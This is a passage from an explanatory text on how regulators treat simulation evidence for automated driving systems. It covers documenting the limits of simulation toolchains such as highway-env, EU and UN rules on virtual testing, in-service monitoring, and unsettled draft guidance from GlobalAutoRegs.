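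Simulation is one required part of the evidence. The text put to the vote included an amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For highway-env, such a document would have to mention that lead vehicles seldom brake hard, that agents receive exact positions, that the motion calculation moves braking cars too far, and that the road has no construction zones. An assessor could then see which claims need evidence from elsewhere.

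European law already contained similar requirements. The EU's approval rules for automated driving include criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, which leave the human driver responsible, has an annex on the credibility of such toolchains.

The new rules also require manufacturers to monitor a vehicle's performance in service and report on it after it goes on sale. The conditions from a simulated car-following test could also be used in this monitoring. A fleet could record how hard lead vehicles brake, how often gaps become unrecoverable and how quickly its own cars respond. If lead vehicles brake harder than the limit used in the proof, engineers can raise the limit, recalculate the safe distances and rerun the tests.

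How strictly authorities will judge simulation evidence is not yet settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on interpreting the requirements and the evidence for them. The drafters expected to restructure this guidance for a meeting in September 2026. UN experts are also discussing whether virtual tests could be an optional alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations. One proposal, from the United Kingdom and the European Commission, builds on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists the role of authorities and technical services among the open issues.
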